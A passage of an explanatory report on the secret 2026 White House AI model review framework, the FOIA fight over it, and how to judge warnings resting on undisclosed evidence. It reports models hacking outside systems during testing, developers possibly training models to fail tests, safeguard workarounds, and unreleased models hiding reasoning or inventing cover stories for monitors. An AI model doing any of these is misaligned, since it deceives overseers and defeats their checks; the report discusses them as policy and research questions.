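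CAISI was already not publishing reports on new American models before the June instruction, though the instruction may have prolonged this. Businesses still get the warnings about Chinese models that Budd valued, but American researchers get very little information about the models that American companies are preparing to release.

### The decision not to publish the framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the review framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told Axios that the White House was not "going to broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, staff went through the document with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would share the details only with participating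 companies, and that the June order doesn't require publication.

Axios reported in September that officials did not let even those companies scan or photograph the document containing the rules, so they were essentially relying on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one.

Semafor reported that the White House did not respond when asked why it was keeping the framework private. Officials had told companies they planned a public event to promote it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

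Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly had written to the administration the day before the meeting. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) released on August 4, they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". That format would require officials to separate the dangerous facts from the rest. The senators asked what standards and legal powers officials use to restrict a model, whether outside experts can help with the benchmarks, and how a company can contest a decision. They also asked how officials record changes they informally tell a company to make. Without a record, a request made by telephone might leave nothing for Congress or a court to examine.

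The senators' main argument was that customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown of Fable 5. That shows what investors expected, but the letter gives no figures for customers who switched. A week after the senators' deadline, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

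### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that aims to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7. According to its *Complaint* (2026), Cairncross's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau did not respond in time to the group's request for faster handling. The group sued on September 1.

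The group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for giving them access and the legal authority for the arrangement. It does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to collect and prioritise reports of software flaws.

Protect Democracy asked the court to hurry because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. FOIA requests often take a long time even without a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

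The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, handing over 132 pages by mid-September, but they were almost entirely blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month but the administration later declined to produce key documents. Cairncross's office sent the refusal on October 30, in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists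 the records without revealing their contents. The agencies found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

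The index alone shows that officials were approving early users before they had finished the rules, because the messages it lists about trusted partners begin five weeks before the date on the framework.

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. That FOIA exemption covers only properly classified information, yet an official had called the framework unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterward. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided a senior official directs the decision. Alternatively, the framework may contain a few classified passages. In that case the agency would normally have to release the rest, but the letter says no part can reasonably be separated out.

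The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It would naturally cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it is less obvious why it should cover rules the government wrote.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. If the two sides don't settle, a judge will decide whether the exemptions apply, and may read the records in private. The government has to justify its refusal, but judges usually defer to officials on national security.

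### The case for secrecy

The White House has made little public effort to defend its secrecy, but there are good arguments for some of it. If a detailed test report explains how evaluators got a model to break into a network, including the prompts, the software tools and the way around the safeguards, an attacker can follow the same steps.

Tests also lose their value once developers know the questions. A model that has trained on them may score well without having the general skill the test is meant to measure. This can happen by accident, because the web text that models learn from may include the questions. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also train its model to fail those particular questions. Officials relying on the test would then clear a dangerous model.

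A published threshold could help foreign governments. If the NSA announced that a model became dangerous once it could defeat a certain kind of defence, a foreign intelligence service would learn which American systems the agency considered vulnerable and could direct its own AI research at them.

Companies may also share more if they trust officials to keep it private. If the scheme is voluntary, a developer that fears leaks can decline to take part. Those that do take part hand over an unreleased product and the names of customers, and let officials look for embarrassing weaknesses. Two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which would have made a bad test result especially costly.

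UK AISI publishes some of its test scores and companies still give it their models early, which suggests that companies can tolerate some publicity. But UK AISI also withholds a lot, so its record does not show that they would accept full disclosure.

Finally, officials can release a withheld document later but cannot take back one they have released, which is a good reason for caution when the harm is uncertain. But this reason is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because a report on a model may be of little use to anyone a year later.

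### The case for publishing

Londoño (2026) argues against secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In his view, the point of government testing is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret process cannot do. Outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. If officials approve a model, outsiders can't tell whether it is safe or whether the officials missed a flaw or did a favour for a friend. A decision to block a model raises the same doubts, as the Fable 5 shutdown did. Londoño accepts that the government should classify details that would help attackers, but thinks it can do so without hiding the whole process.

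The AI Now Institute, which criticizes the power of large technology companies, has similar complaints. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow there, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" and cannot see who is shaping the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

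These critics want very different policies, and because of the secrecy, they can only guess at the current one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that he expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. According to the article in which Ibrahim appeared, leaks suggested that the framework ignored many of the main concerns about AI safety. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the rules are too strict in some respects and too lax in others. If the government published the seven pages, its critics could argue about the same text.

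Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. Companies that make open models are unsure whether they could submit them. According to Semafor, companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The damage may be limited, since the leaked definition covers only the most capable closed models and many small developers would fall outside it.

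Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Early access to a model that finds software flaws lets a bank repair its systems before its competitors can. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has a record of setting companies against one another and of punishing AI companies that limit how it may use their products. No one has shown that officials favoured some companies over others under this framework. But critics cannot check without the criteria or the list of partners, and honest officials cannot clear themselves of suspicion.

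Outsiders can correct mistakes only in documents they can read. Readers could spot the mismatched dates in the September advisory on distillation because the agencies had published it. A similar error in an unpublished evaluation could influence decisions for months.

Protect Democracy's complaint makes the same point about the break-in at Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Other developers could learn from both, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure or whether its rules conflict with the safeguards they were adding. The comparison is not exact, because publishing an account of a past incident reveals less than publishing a test that officials plan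 to use again.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the tests and the framework as a single secret, though the balance between secrecy and disclosure is different for each.

### Exploit details

The reason for secrecy is clearest for working attack instructions. An attacker can use them immediately, while defenders may need weeks to install a fix. The public gains little from seeing them, because voters and legislators can judge the danger if they know that a model found a serious flaw in a common program, how often the model succeeds, and how much human help it needs.

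The need for secrecy usually ends once users have installed the fix. Publication then helps defenders look for similar flaws and lets outsiders check the original claim. The same is true of methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's report on Fable 5 might have helped attackers in June, but the case for hiding it weakened after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. Releasing it now could help settle whether the government overreacted. Officials would first have to check that the method doesn't work on other models, which justifies a delay of months but not the ten years that classification can last.

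### Test questions and scores

Officials have good reason to keep test questions secret while they are using them. Questions about weapons may contain secret information, and any published question may end up in the next model's training data. Experts still need some way to judge whether a test is good. Officials can meet much of that need by describing the method, publishing a few sample questions and releasing old questions after retiring them.

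The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify keeping the scores secret. The joint report on Kimi K3 used both public and private tests and still gave detailed results. According to NIST, four closed models already on the market had completed the simulated network attack, and the most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Readers could see from those figures how fast the danger was growing, and developers got no questions to train on. CAISI can also publish at length, as it did in its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

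Scores for unreleased American models are more sensitive. Spies could use them to work out which company's weights are worth stealing, and competitors could learn what is achievable. Most of that danger ends when the company releases or announces the model. After that, customers need to know what the model can do, and the main effect of keeping the scores secret is that the company and the government avoid awkward questions.

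### The threshold

Whether to keep the threshold for a covered model secret is harder to decide. The threshold combines a classified level of hacking ability with a written description of the models the framework covers. A developer who knew the exact level could adjust a model to score just below it. Keeping the test questions secret makes this harder but not impossible, because the developer could roughly estimate the model's score using similar public tests.

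But a developer that wants to avoid a voluntary review can decline it, which is easier than cheating. The argument about gaming therefore makes most sense if companies feel unable to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Officials can't easily reject that description while relying on the fear that companies will cheat to escape the scheme.

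The public has a strong interest in knowing roughly where the threshold is. Developers need to plan, and Congress needs to judge whether the scheme catches dangerous models. If officials moved the threshold to help or hurt a particular company, only people with access to the classified figure could notice. Biden's order made its threshold public, but that threshold was based on the size of a training run and revealed nothing about American defences, while one based on hacking skill could reveal more.

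Officials could keep the exact figure secret and publish a definition in plain language, such as "a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help". Londoño sees no justification for hiding the meaning of "covered model" or "state of the art", and it is hard to think of one. Having to publish the definitions might also push officials to write clear ones, which the framework reportedly lacks.

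### The list of participants

Naming the developers that submit models would do little harm. Reporters have already named many of the companies at the August meeting, and Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A developer might reasonably want to keep its submission dates secret, since they could reveal when it plans to launch a product.

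Whether to keep the trusted partners' names secret is a harder question. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which competitors could use to win business. Thieves could also use the names to choose targets, since a small hospital with early access to a powerful hacking model might be easier to break into than the company that built the model. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor in April.

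But once officials decide which customers may use a model early, the list is also a record of government decisions. The public has an interest in knowing whether officials favored political donors, foreign companies or a few large banks. Officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of customers in each industry now, without naming any of them. They could add the names once the model is on general sale, when early access no longer makes a customer a special target. A customer with a continuing security problem could ask to remain unnamed.

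### The legal authority

Publishing the legal basis for the framework seems unlikely to help anyone attack a computer. Knowing which statute officials cite would not help a developer train a model to evade the tests, and it would tell a foreign government nothing about American weaknesses. The laws themselves are already public, so secrecy hides only which ones officials believe they are using.

Disclosing the legal basis for a government request has high public value because that basis determines whether a company may refuse. Disclosure also lets Congress see which law to change and gives a judge something to review. In the Fable 5 case, lawyers could check the government's claims against the regulations once Bloomberg had published the restriction letter. They could not have done so knowing only that officials had a national security concern.

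One argument for secrecy does apply here. Government lawyers may give franker advice if they expect it to stay private, and FOIA protects such advice. The October index lists only one record on legal authority, the May draft of an executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government has a reasonable case for withholding the lawyers' comments on the draft, but not for withholding their conclusion, which officials could give in a sentence. They might say that a purely voluntary scheme needs no special statute, or name the powers they would use if a company refused.

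The lawsuit may never produce that sentence, because FOIA entitles people to existing records, not to answers to their questions. The five senators asked the question directly in August, and officials could answer it without a classified annex.

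## Do leaders' actions show that they know something the public does not?

When officials won't publish their test results or name the law they are relying on, people try to infer what officials know from their actions. Two common arguments of this kind reach opposite conclusions. According to one, governments would stop AI development if the danger were real, so it can't be. According to the other, governments are running classified tests and restricting models, so they must know something terrible.

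### What the two arguments assume

Both arguments assume that leaders have been told about the danger, believe what they hear, can act on it, and base their decision on it. The first argument needs all four assumptions, because AI development will continue however dangerous it is if leaders have never heard of the danger, doubt it, lack the power to stop it, or care more about beating China. The second argument can take the power to act for granted, since leaders have acted. But it also needs their information to be secret, because public information, such as a newspaper article, can alarm a president too.

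Leaders often know less than either argument requires. On September 14, 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). As a party leader, Schumer may have known more than his colleagues, but his request suggests that most senators did not have the answers. ABC News reported in November that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. He would have had less need for that report if he already had conclusive secret evidence.

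Inaction does not prove ignorance, though. Some US officials knew about Mythos Preview in early March 2026, but their behaviour did not show it.

Leaders may also hear a warning and reject it, as Trump did in his "hoax" posts in September. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council due to report on the risks, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

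Even leaders who are convinced may have little power. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in the podcast interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2025) that a serious response to job losses from AI would have required Congress, which was "just not in the cards". In his view, the closest the administration came to regulation was requiring leading companies to share their safety test results, and some chief executives estimated that this took one day of employee work. The export controls of June 2026 showed that officials can take one company's models off the market, but stopping research at every company would require much broader authority.

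Leaders may act on AI for reasons other than secret knowledge. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buchanan helped develop those controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he traces his conviction that computing power would drive AI progress to public sources, including a 2020 research paper and OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Officials justified the controls by citing other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and cryptology. Buchanan says the policies "don't need AGI assumptions", meaning they make sense even if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

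Competition with China also gives leaders a reason to tolerate danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Biden's senior aides said in private that every move was meant to keep China from winning. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies. If that is right, the government might have let AI development continue despite considerable danger, so the lack of a halt is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

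Classified testing is also weak evidence that leaders are alarmed, because people test for a risk when they don't know whether it is real. A blog post by MindStudio, an AI software company, describes a senior White House official who considered the biological risk from AI overblown but still wanted the government to be able to test for it. The account is second-hand and comes from a vendor, but the official's position is sensible.

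A government can even publish an alarming finding about AI without halting its development. On November 18, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for attacks in the United States during covert tests, each in less than 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, responded by planning a hearing for January and called the threat "no longer theoretical" (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026).

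### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much an action can reveal. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that officials hold secret evidence of a severe risk of losing control of AI. Suppose also that officials with such evidence have an 80% chance of setting up classified testing, and that officials without it have a 50% chance because the danger of cyberattacks would be reason enough.

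Imagine 1,000 governments that match these assumptions. Of the 100 that hold the evidence, 80 set up classified testing. Of the 900 that don't, 450 do so anyway. A government with classified testing is therefore one of 530, of which 80 hold the evidence:

80 / (80 + 450) = 15%

Now suppose that the government imposes no halt on AI development. Officials with the evidence might still hold back for any of the reasons above, so give that a probability of 60%. Without the evidence it is 90%. Of the 80 governments that hold the evidence and test, 48 impose no halt, and of the other 450, 405 impose none:

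48 / (48 + 405) = 11%

Together, the two actions raise the estimate from 10% to about 11%. The testing is 1.6 times as likely if the evidence exists as if it doesn't, and the lack of a halt is two-thirds as likely, so they almost cancel out whatever the starting estimate. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 52%.

The second step assumes that governments that test are as likely to impose a halt as those that don't, both among governments that hold the evidence and among those that lack it. This is doubtful, because alarmed officials might treat testing as a substitute for a halt. If 80% of the governments that hold the evidence and test imposed no halt, instead of 60%, the final figure would be 14%.

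The result depends much more on how likely leaders would be to take each action for other reasons. Each row of the table after the first changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | After classified testing | After no halt as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15% | 11% |
| Officials without the evidence rarely set up testing (10%, not 50%) | 47% | 37% |
| Officials without the evidence often set up testing (70%, not 50%) | 11% | 8% |
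| Officials with the evidence almost always impose a halt (no halt 10%, not 60%) | 15% | 2% |

People who think governments "must know something" are in effect relying on the second row. They take secret tests as evidence of hidden knowledge because they underestimate how many ordinary reasons officials have for classified testing. People who think governments "would stop it" are relying on the last row, and they overestimate how readily leaders would call a halt.

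An action is the strongest evidence of a secret when it would be hard to explain otherwise. On the original numbers, an actual halt would raise the estimate from 15% to 42%, though some other reason would still be more likely. In one real case, on December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in current methods. The switch was already US policy, but the sudden urgency was a clue that something was being kept secret. That secret concerned encryption, though, and did not show that officials had evidence about loss of control.

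### What have former officials said?

People who have worked in government could answer the question more directly. Buchanan's evidence in his interview with Klein was fairly ordinary, though the interview's title suggests that he revealed hidden knowledge. He said he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear" in the White House and expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, probably during Trump's term. He didn't mention any secret evidence, and Klein didn't ask whether any existed.

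Buchanan's examples mostly come from public material. The White House had followed the Chinese company DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its first coding system, and officials read its papers. Heads of AI companies told officials that powerful AI was coming "much sooner than you think" and that they should get ready, but made few specific requests. Buchanan also recalled that after a long public consultation, the administration concluded in July 2024 that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict open-weight models. It would have been strange for officials to publish that conclusion if they had secret proof of an imminent catastrophe.

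Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objected to the interview for a different reason. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he complained that Klein had presented AGI as nearly certain to arrive soon, though he agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came. They disagreed about how to read the trends, so an outsider could follow the argument without access to classified information.

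Buchanan's silence about secret evidence is only weak evidence that there was none. He had worked in a secure room for four years and could not legally have described classified findings on a podcast. When the ChinaTalk interview turned to which countries were good at finding software flaws and which at exploiting them, he said there were "limits to what we can say in this setting about offensive cyber". That confirms that the government has secrets about hacking, which is unsurprising.

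Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had wider access to secrets than Buchanan. Three days before leaving office in January 2025, he called Axios to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. He listed the spread of lethal weapons, job losses and misinformation, all dangers that experts were already discussing in public. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer". He may have left something out, but because he was trying to alarm the country, he had reason to at least hint at any worse evidence.

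More recent former officials have mostly worried about the government's ability to test AI and about who controls the results. Jake Taylor, who set up the government's AI testing centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. He cites public incidents, including reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during testing, and he calls for public benchmarks. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who joined OpenAI in 2026, fears that testing and access will become concentrated in classified channels, and worries about what those channels could hide and whom they could empower.

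Analysts, former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press in September that AI companies seemed to be using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. The story attributes this view to the group as a whole, so it is unclear how many evaluators held it. An evaluator could believe both that the companies were acting out of self-interest and that the danger was real.

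No former official is known to have said outright whether the government holds secret evidence of a severe loss-of-control risk. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Buchanan and Sullivan left office more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who signed the security executives' letter in June, had lost his job by late 2025. None of them can rule out that the NSA discovered something in the summer of 2026.

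### Do the companies hold the decisive evidence?

Buchanan and Sullivan both suggested that any secret knowledge about AI may lie with companies rather than the government. Buchanan told Klein that the Defense Department had paid for most of the revolutionary technologies of the past century, including nuclear weapons, GPS and the early internet. That funding gave the government an understanding of the technology that it "by default" lacks with AI. Sullivan said that companies with the power of nation-states were developing AI outside government and security clearances. In late 2025 Buchanan called the government's ability to understand such technologies "nascent". He thought it had improved under Biden but feared that it was getting worse as skilled people left the intelligence agencies.

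A Semafor columnist writing about the unpublished review framework thinks the Trump administration isn't hiding knowledge of AI risks, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argues that companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and that the framework's real purpose is to give officials a head start on new AI abilities. A government would want to keep that advantage private because it could use those abilities for hacking and defence.

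The events of 2026 mostly support this view. Officials learned about Mythos Preview from Anthropic, and about the weaknesses in encryption from Anthropic and OpenAI. But governments know some things that companies don't, such as what their spies learn about Chinese laboratories and how a model performs against classified networks. Evidence about hacking could therefore come from either companies or governments.

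Evidence about loss of control is more likely to come from inside the companies, because they see failures that happen before release. US government testing concentrates on hacking and weapons, so officials have few ways to find such a failure unless a company reports it. This is a reason to start the calculation at less than 10%, at least for evidence that governments hold and companies lack.

A company's behaviour is a better clue than a government's to whether leaders know something the public does not. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is harder to dismiss than a speech. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look responsible. To judge what the pause shows, outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what prompted it.

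### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders see only an unrepresentative part of what officials do. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building harmful abilities for governments to use, "we wouldn't know". Leaks reveal some of what is hidden, but people leak to help their side of an argument and reporters prefer dramatic stories, so a test that found nothing alarming is unlikely to reach a newspaper. Leaking a classified result can also lead to prison, while gossiping about a colleague is much less risky. This may be why the public has learned a lot about which officials quarrelled in 2026 but little about what their tests found.

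Classification can make ordinary material look important. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes those behind the June order's benchmark as "a small group of national security actors", and such bodies routinely classify much of their work. The 2009 order on classification tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, but an official who releases something harmful has much more to fear than one who keeps too much secret. The benchmark may be secret because it contains a frightening discovery, or mainly because the NSA runs it.

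Agencies in the administration have also competed for control of AI testing, and the winner could expect money, staff and early access to the best systems. This gives each agency a reason to stress the dangers it is best equipped to handle and to classify results that a rival might question. The White House later drew CAISI's officials closer, perhaps because of new evidence, poor coordination or a wish for control. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", which suggests improvisation more than a plan based on hidden knowledge.

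Habit and rivalry make classified testing more likely even when officials have found nothing terrible. This supports the third row of the table, in which such testing barely changes the estimate. Selective leaks are harder to correct for because they can mislead in either direction. A dramatic leak can make weak evidence look strong, and when nothing leaks from a classified test, outsiders can't tell from the silence whether the result was reassuring or alarming.

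## How credible are warnings that rest on undisclosed evidence?

People who can't see the evidence for a warning have to judge it by other signs, which can include the secrecy itself. Rating the same information more highly when it is labeled secret is a rule of thumb called the secrecy heuristic.

### Experiments on secret information

The psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) introduced the term in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, which describes three experiments. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

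The second used two real documents from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's document supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it (Roggeveen, 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). The researchers told some participants that the State Department's document had been classified, and others that the National Security Council's had. On average, people judged a document's information to be better when they thought it had been secret. The researchers assigned the label at random, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference.

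In the third experiment, people read a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' account, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), participants who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate than those who believed it had always been public. They also thought the council had made wiser decisions with it.

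People rated secret information modestly higher in quality than public information, with averages of 7.46 and 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11, according to Richey (2013) in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*

Trusting a secret document more is sometimes reasonable. The researchers accept that secret information is sometimes better, especially in contests between states. Readers who commented on Schneier's post added that officials may write more frankly in private, and that secret documents can draw on both public and classified sources. The psychologists argued in The New York Times that people "inflate" the value of secret information. Their experiments show that labeling information as secret changes how people judge it, but it is harder to show that people then overvalue it.

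The experiments concerned US foreign policy, not AI, and the participants could read the documents. In disputes over AI, the public often knows only that someone claims to have secret evidence. The NSA's telephone surveillance is a closer parallel, because the public could not examine what it collected. The researchers suggested that the programme's secrecy may have led people to assume the information was valuable, but none of the three experiments tested this.

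Visible gaps in a document can have the opposite effect. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. The first of the paper's two experiments had 2,524 participants, recruited online. One group read government documents supporting the official account. Another read the same text with black boxes added over blank space to look like redactions. A control group read recipes.

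On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean stronger belief in a conspiracy, the control group averaged 2.60. The complete documents lowered this to 2.32. People who saw the black boxes averaged 2.52, which was not reliably different from the control group. The boxes undid most of the documents' effect, although they hid nothing. A second experiment also found stronger conspiracy beliefs among people who saw the boxes.

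The two sets of findings are compatible. A formerly secret document that people can read in full may seem to show what officials really thought, while redactions remind readers that officials are still hiding something. If the same holds for AI, the almost entirely redacted pages that the White House science office released in September probably made its critics more suspicious.

Anonymous statements can also be persuasive. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that comments from unnamed officials can raise public support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick surveyed 3,000 American adults in 2018 about hypothetical foreign crises. They slightly preferred openness but cared much more about whether an operation worked. People can't easily judge a warning about AI that way, because they have to decide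 whether to believe it before they know the outcome.

### Iraq and Ukraine

In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used secret intelligence to argue to the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and said that "solid sources" supported every statement. Austin Carson, a political scientist who studies secrecy, told a University of Chicago podcast that the speech showed the role of theatre in using intelligence. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Some government specialists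 had doubted parts of the case, but the published version of the main intelligence assessment left out many of the original's caveats.

Nineteen years later, secret evidence supported a correct warning. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British agencies said bluntly what they thought Moscow intended, as War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and War* describes. Reporters asked the State Department for evidence that Russia was planning to fake a video as a pretext. Its spokesman, Ned Price, said officials declassify information "only when we're confident in that information", according to Outside the Beltway's *Secrecy and Democracy*. Russia invaded later that month, which confirmed the general warning but did not prove the claim about the video. Powell had sounded just as confident, so an official's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of hidden evidence.

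### What AI company insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose post on X alarmed Congress in September, had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He gave up his stake in the company when he quit. Solender reported that Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current employees backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could come within a few years.

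The posts are good evidence of what these three people believe, and they make it harder to argue that Anthropic's chief executive warns of extinction only as marketing. But the quoted statements don't include a test result or any other undisclosed fact. It is also unclear how much of the belief comes from what employees have seen at work. Anthropic's founders created the company out of concern about AI safety, so it attracts people who were already worried.

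The anonymous warnings in November were more specific. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

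| Claim | Who made it | Public evidence | Companies' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone within years | Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, by name | Their posts, which show what they believe | Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years |
| Unreleased models are far more capable than public ones | Unnamed sources | Mathematical proofs by unreleased models from both companies | No denial quoted |
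| Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely | Unnamed sources | None beyond their accounts | OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow releases; Anthropic says it may hold back |
| The strongest models hide their reasoning | Unnamed sources | Research on older models that makes it plausible | No denial quoted |

The claim about capability has the best support, because mathematicians can check the proofs. On hidden reasoning, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions in an experiment published in 2025. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That makes the newer claim plausible, but leaving something out is less serious than inventing a cover story.

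It is uncertain how many employees are worried. Two dozen people can describe the mood inside a company, but they can't show what share of its staff agrees, and some of Mills's sources work elsewhere. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to call a reporter. The article's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", but according to the text, some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

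Some of the alarm concerns models that don't exist yet. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This prediction is about systems smarter than people, and Mills writes that internal models have not yet surpassed people in nearly every field.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the main claim. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The lack of denial adds some weight to the story, since both companies could have called it false, but a company may prefer not to argue with its own employees in public.

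### What may employees tell officials and the public?

The named employees gave opinions, while the anonymous ones described what had happened in tests. Confidentiality agreements may be one reason, since an employee can give an opinion about extinction without revealing a company secret. The agreements normally forbid AI company staff to reveal test results, training methods or product plans, and anyone who breaks one risks dismissal and a lawsuit.

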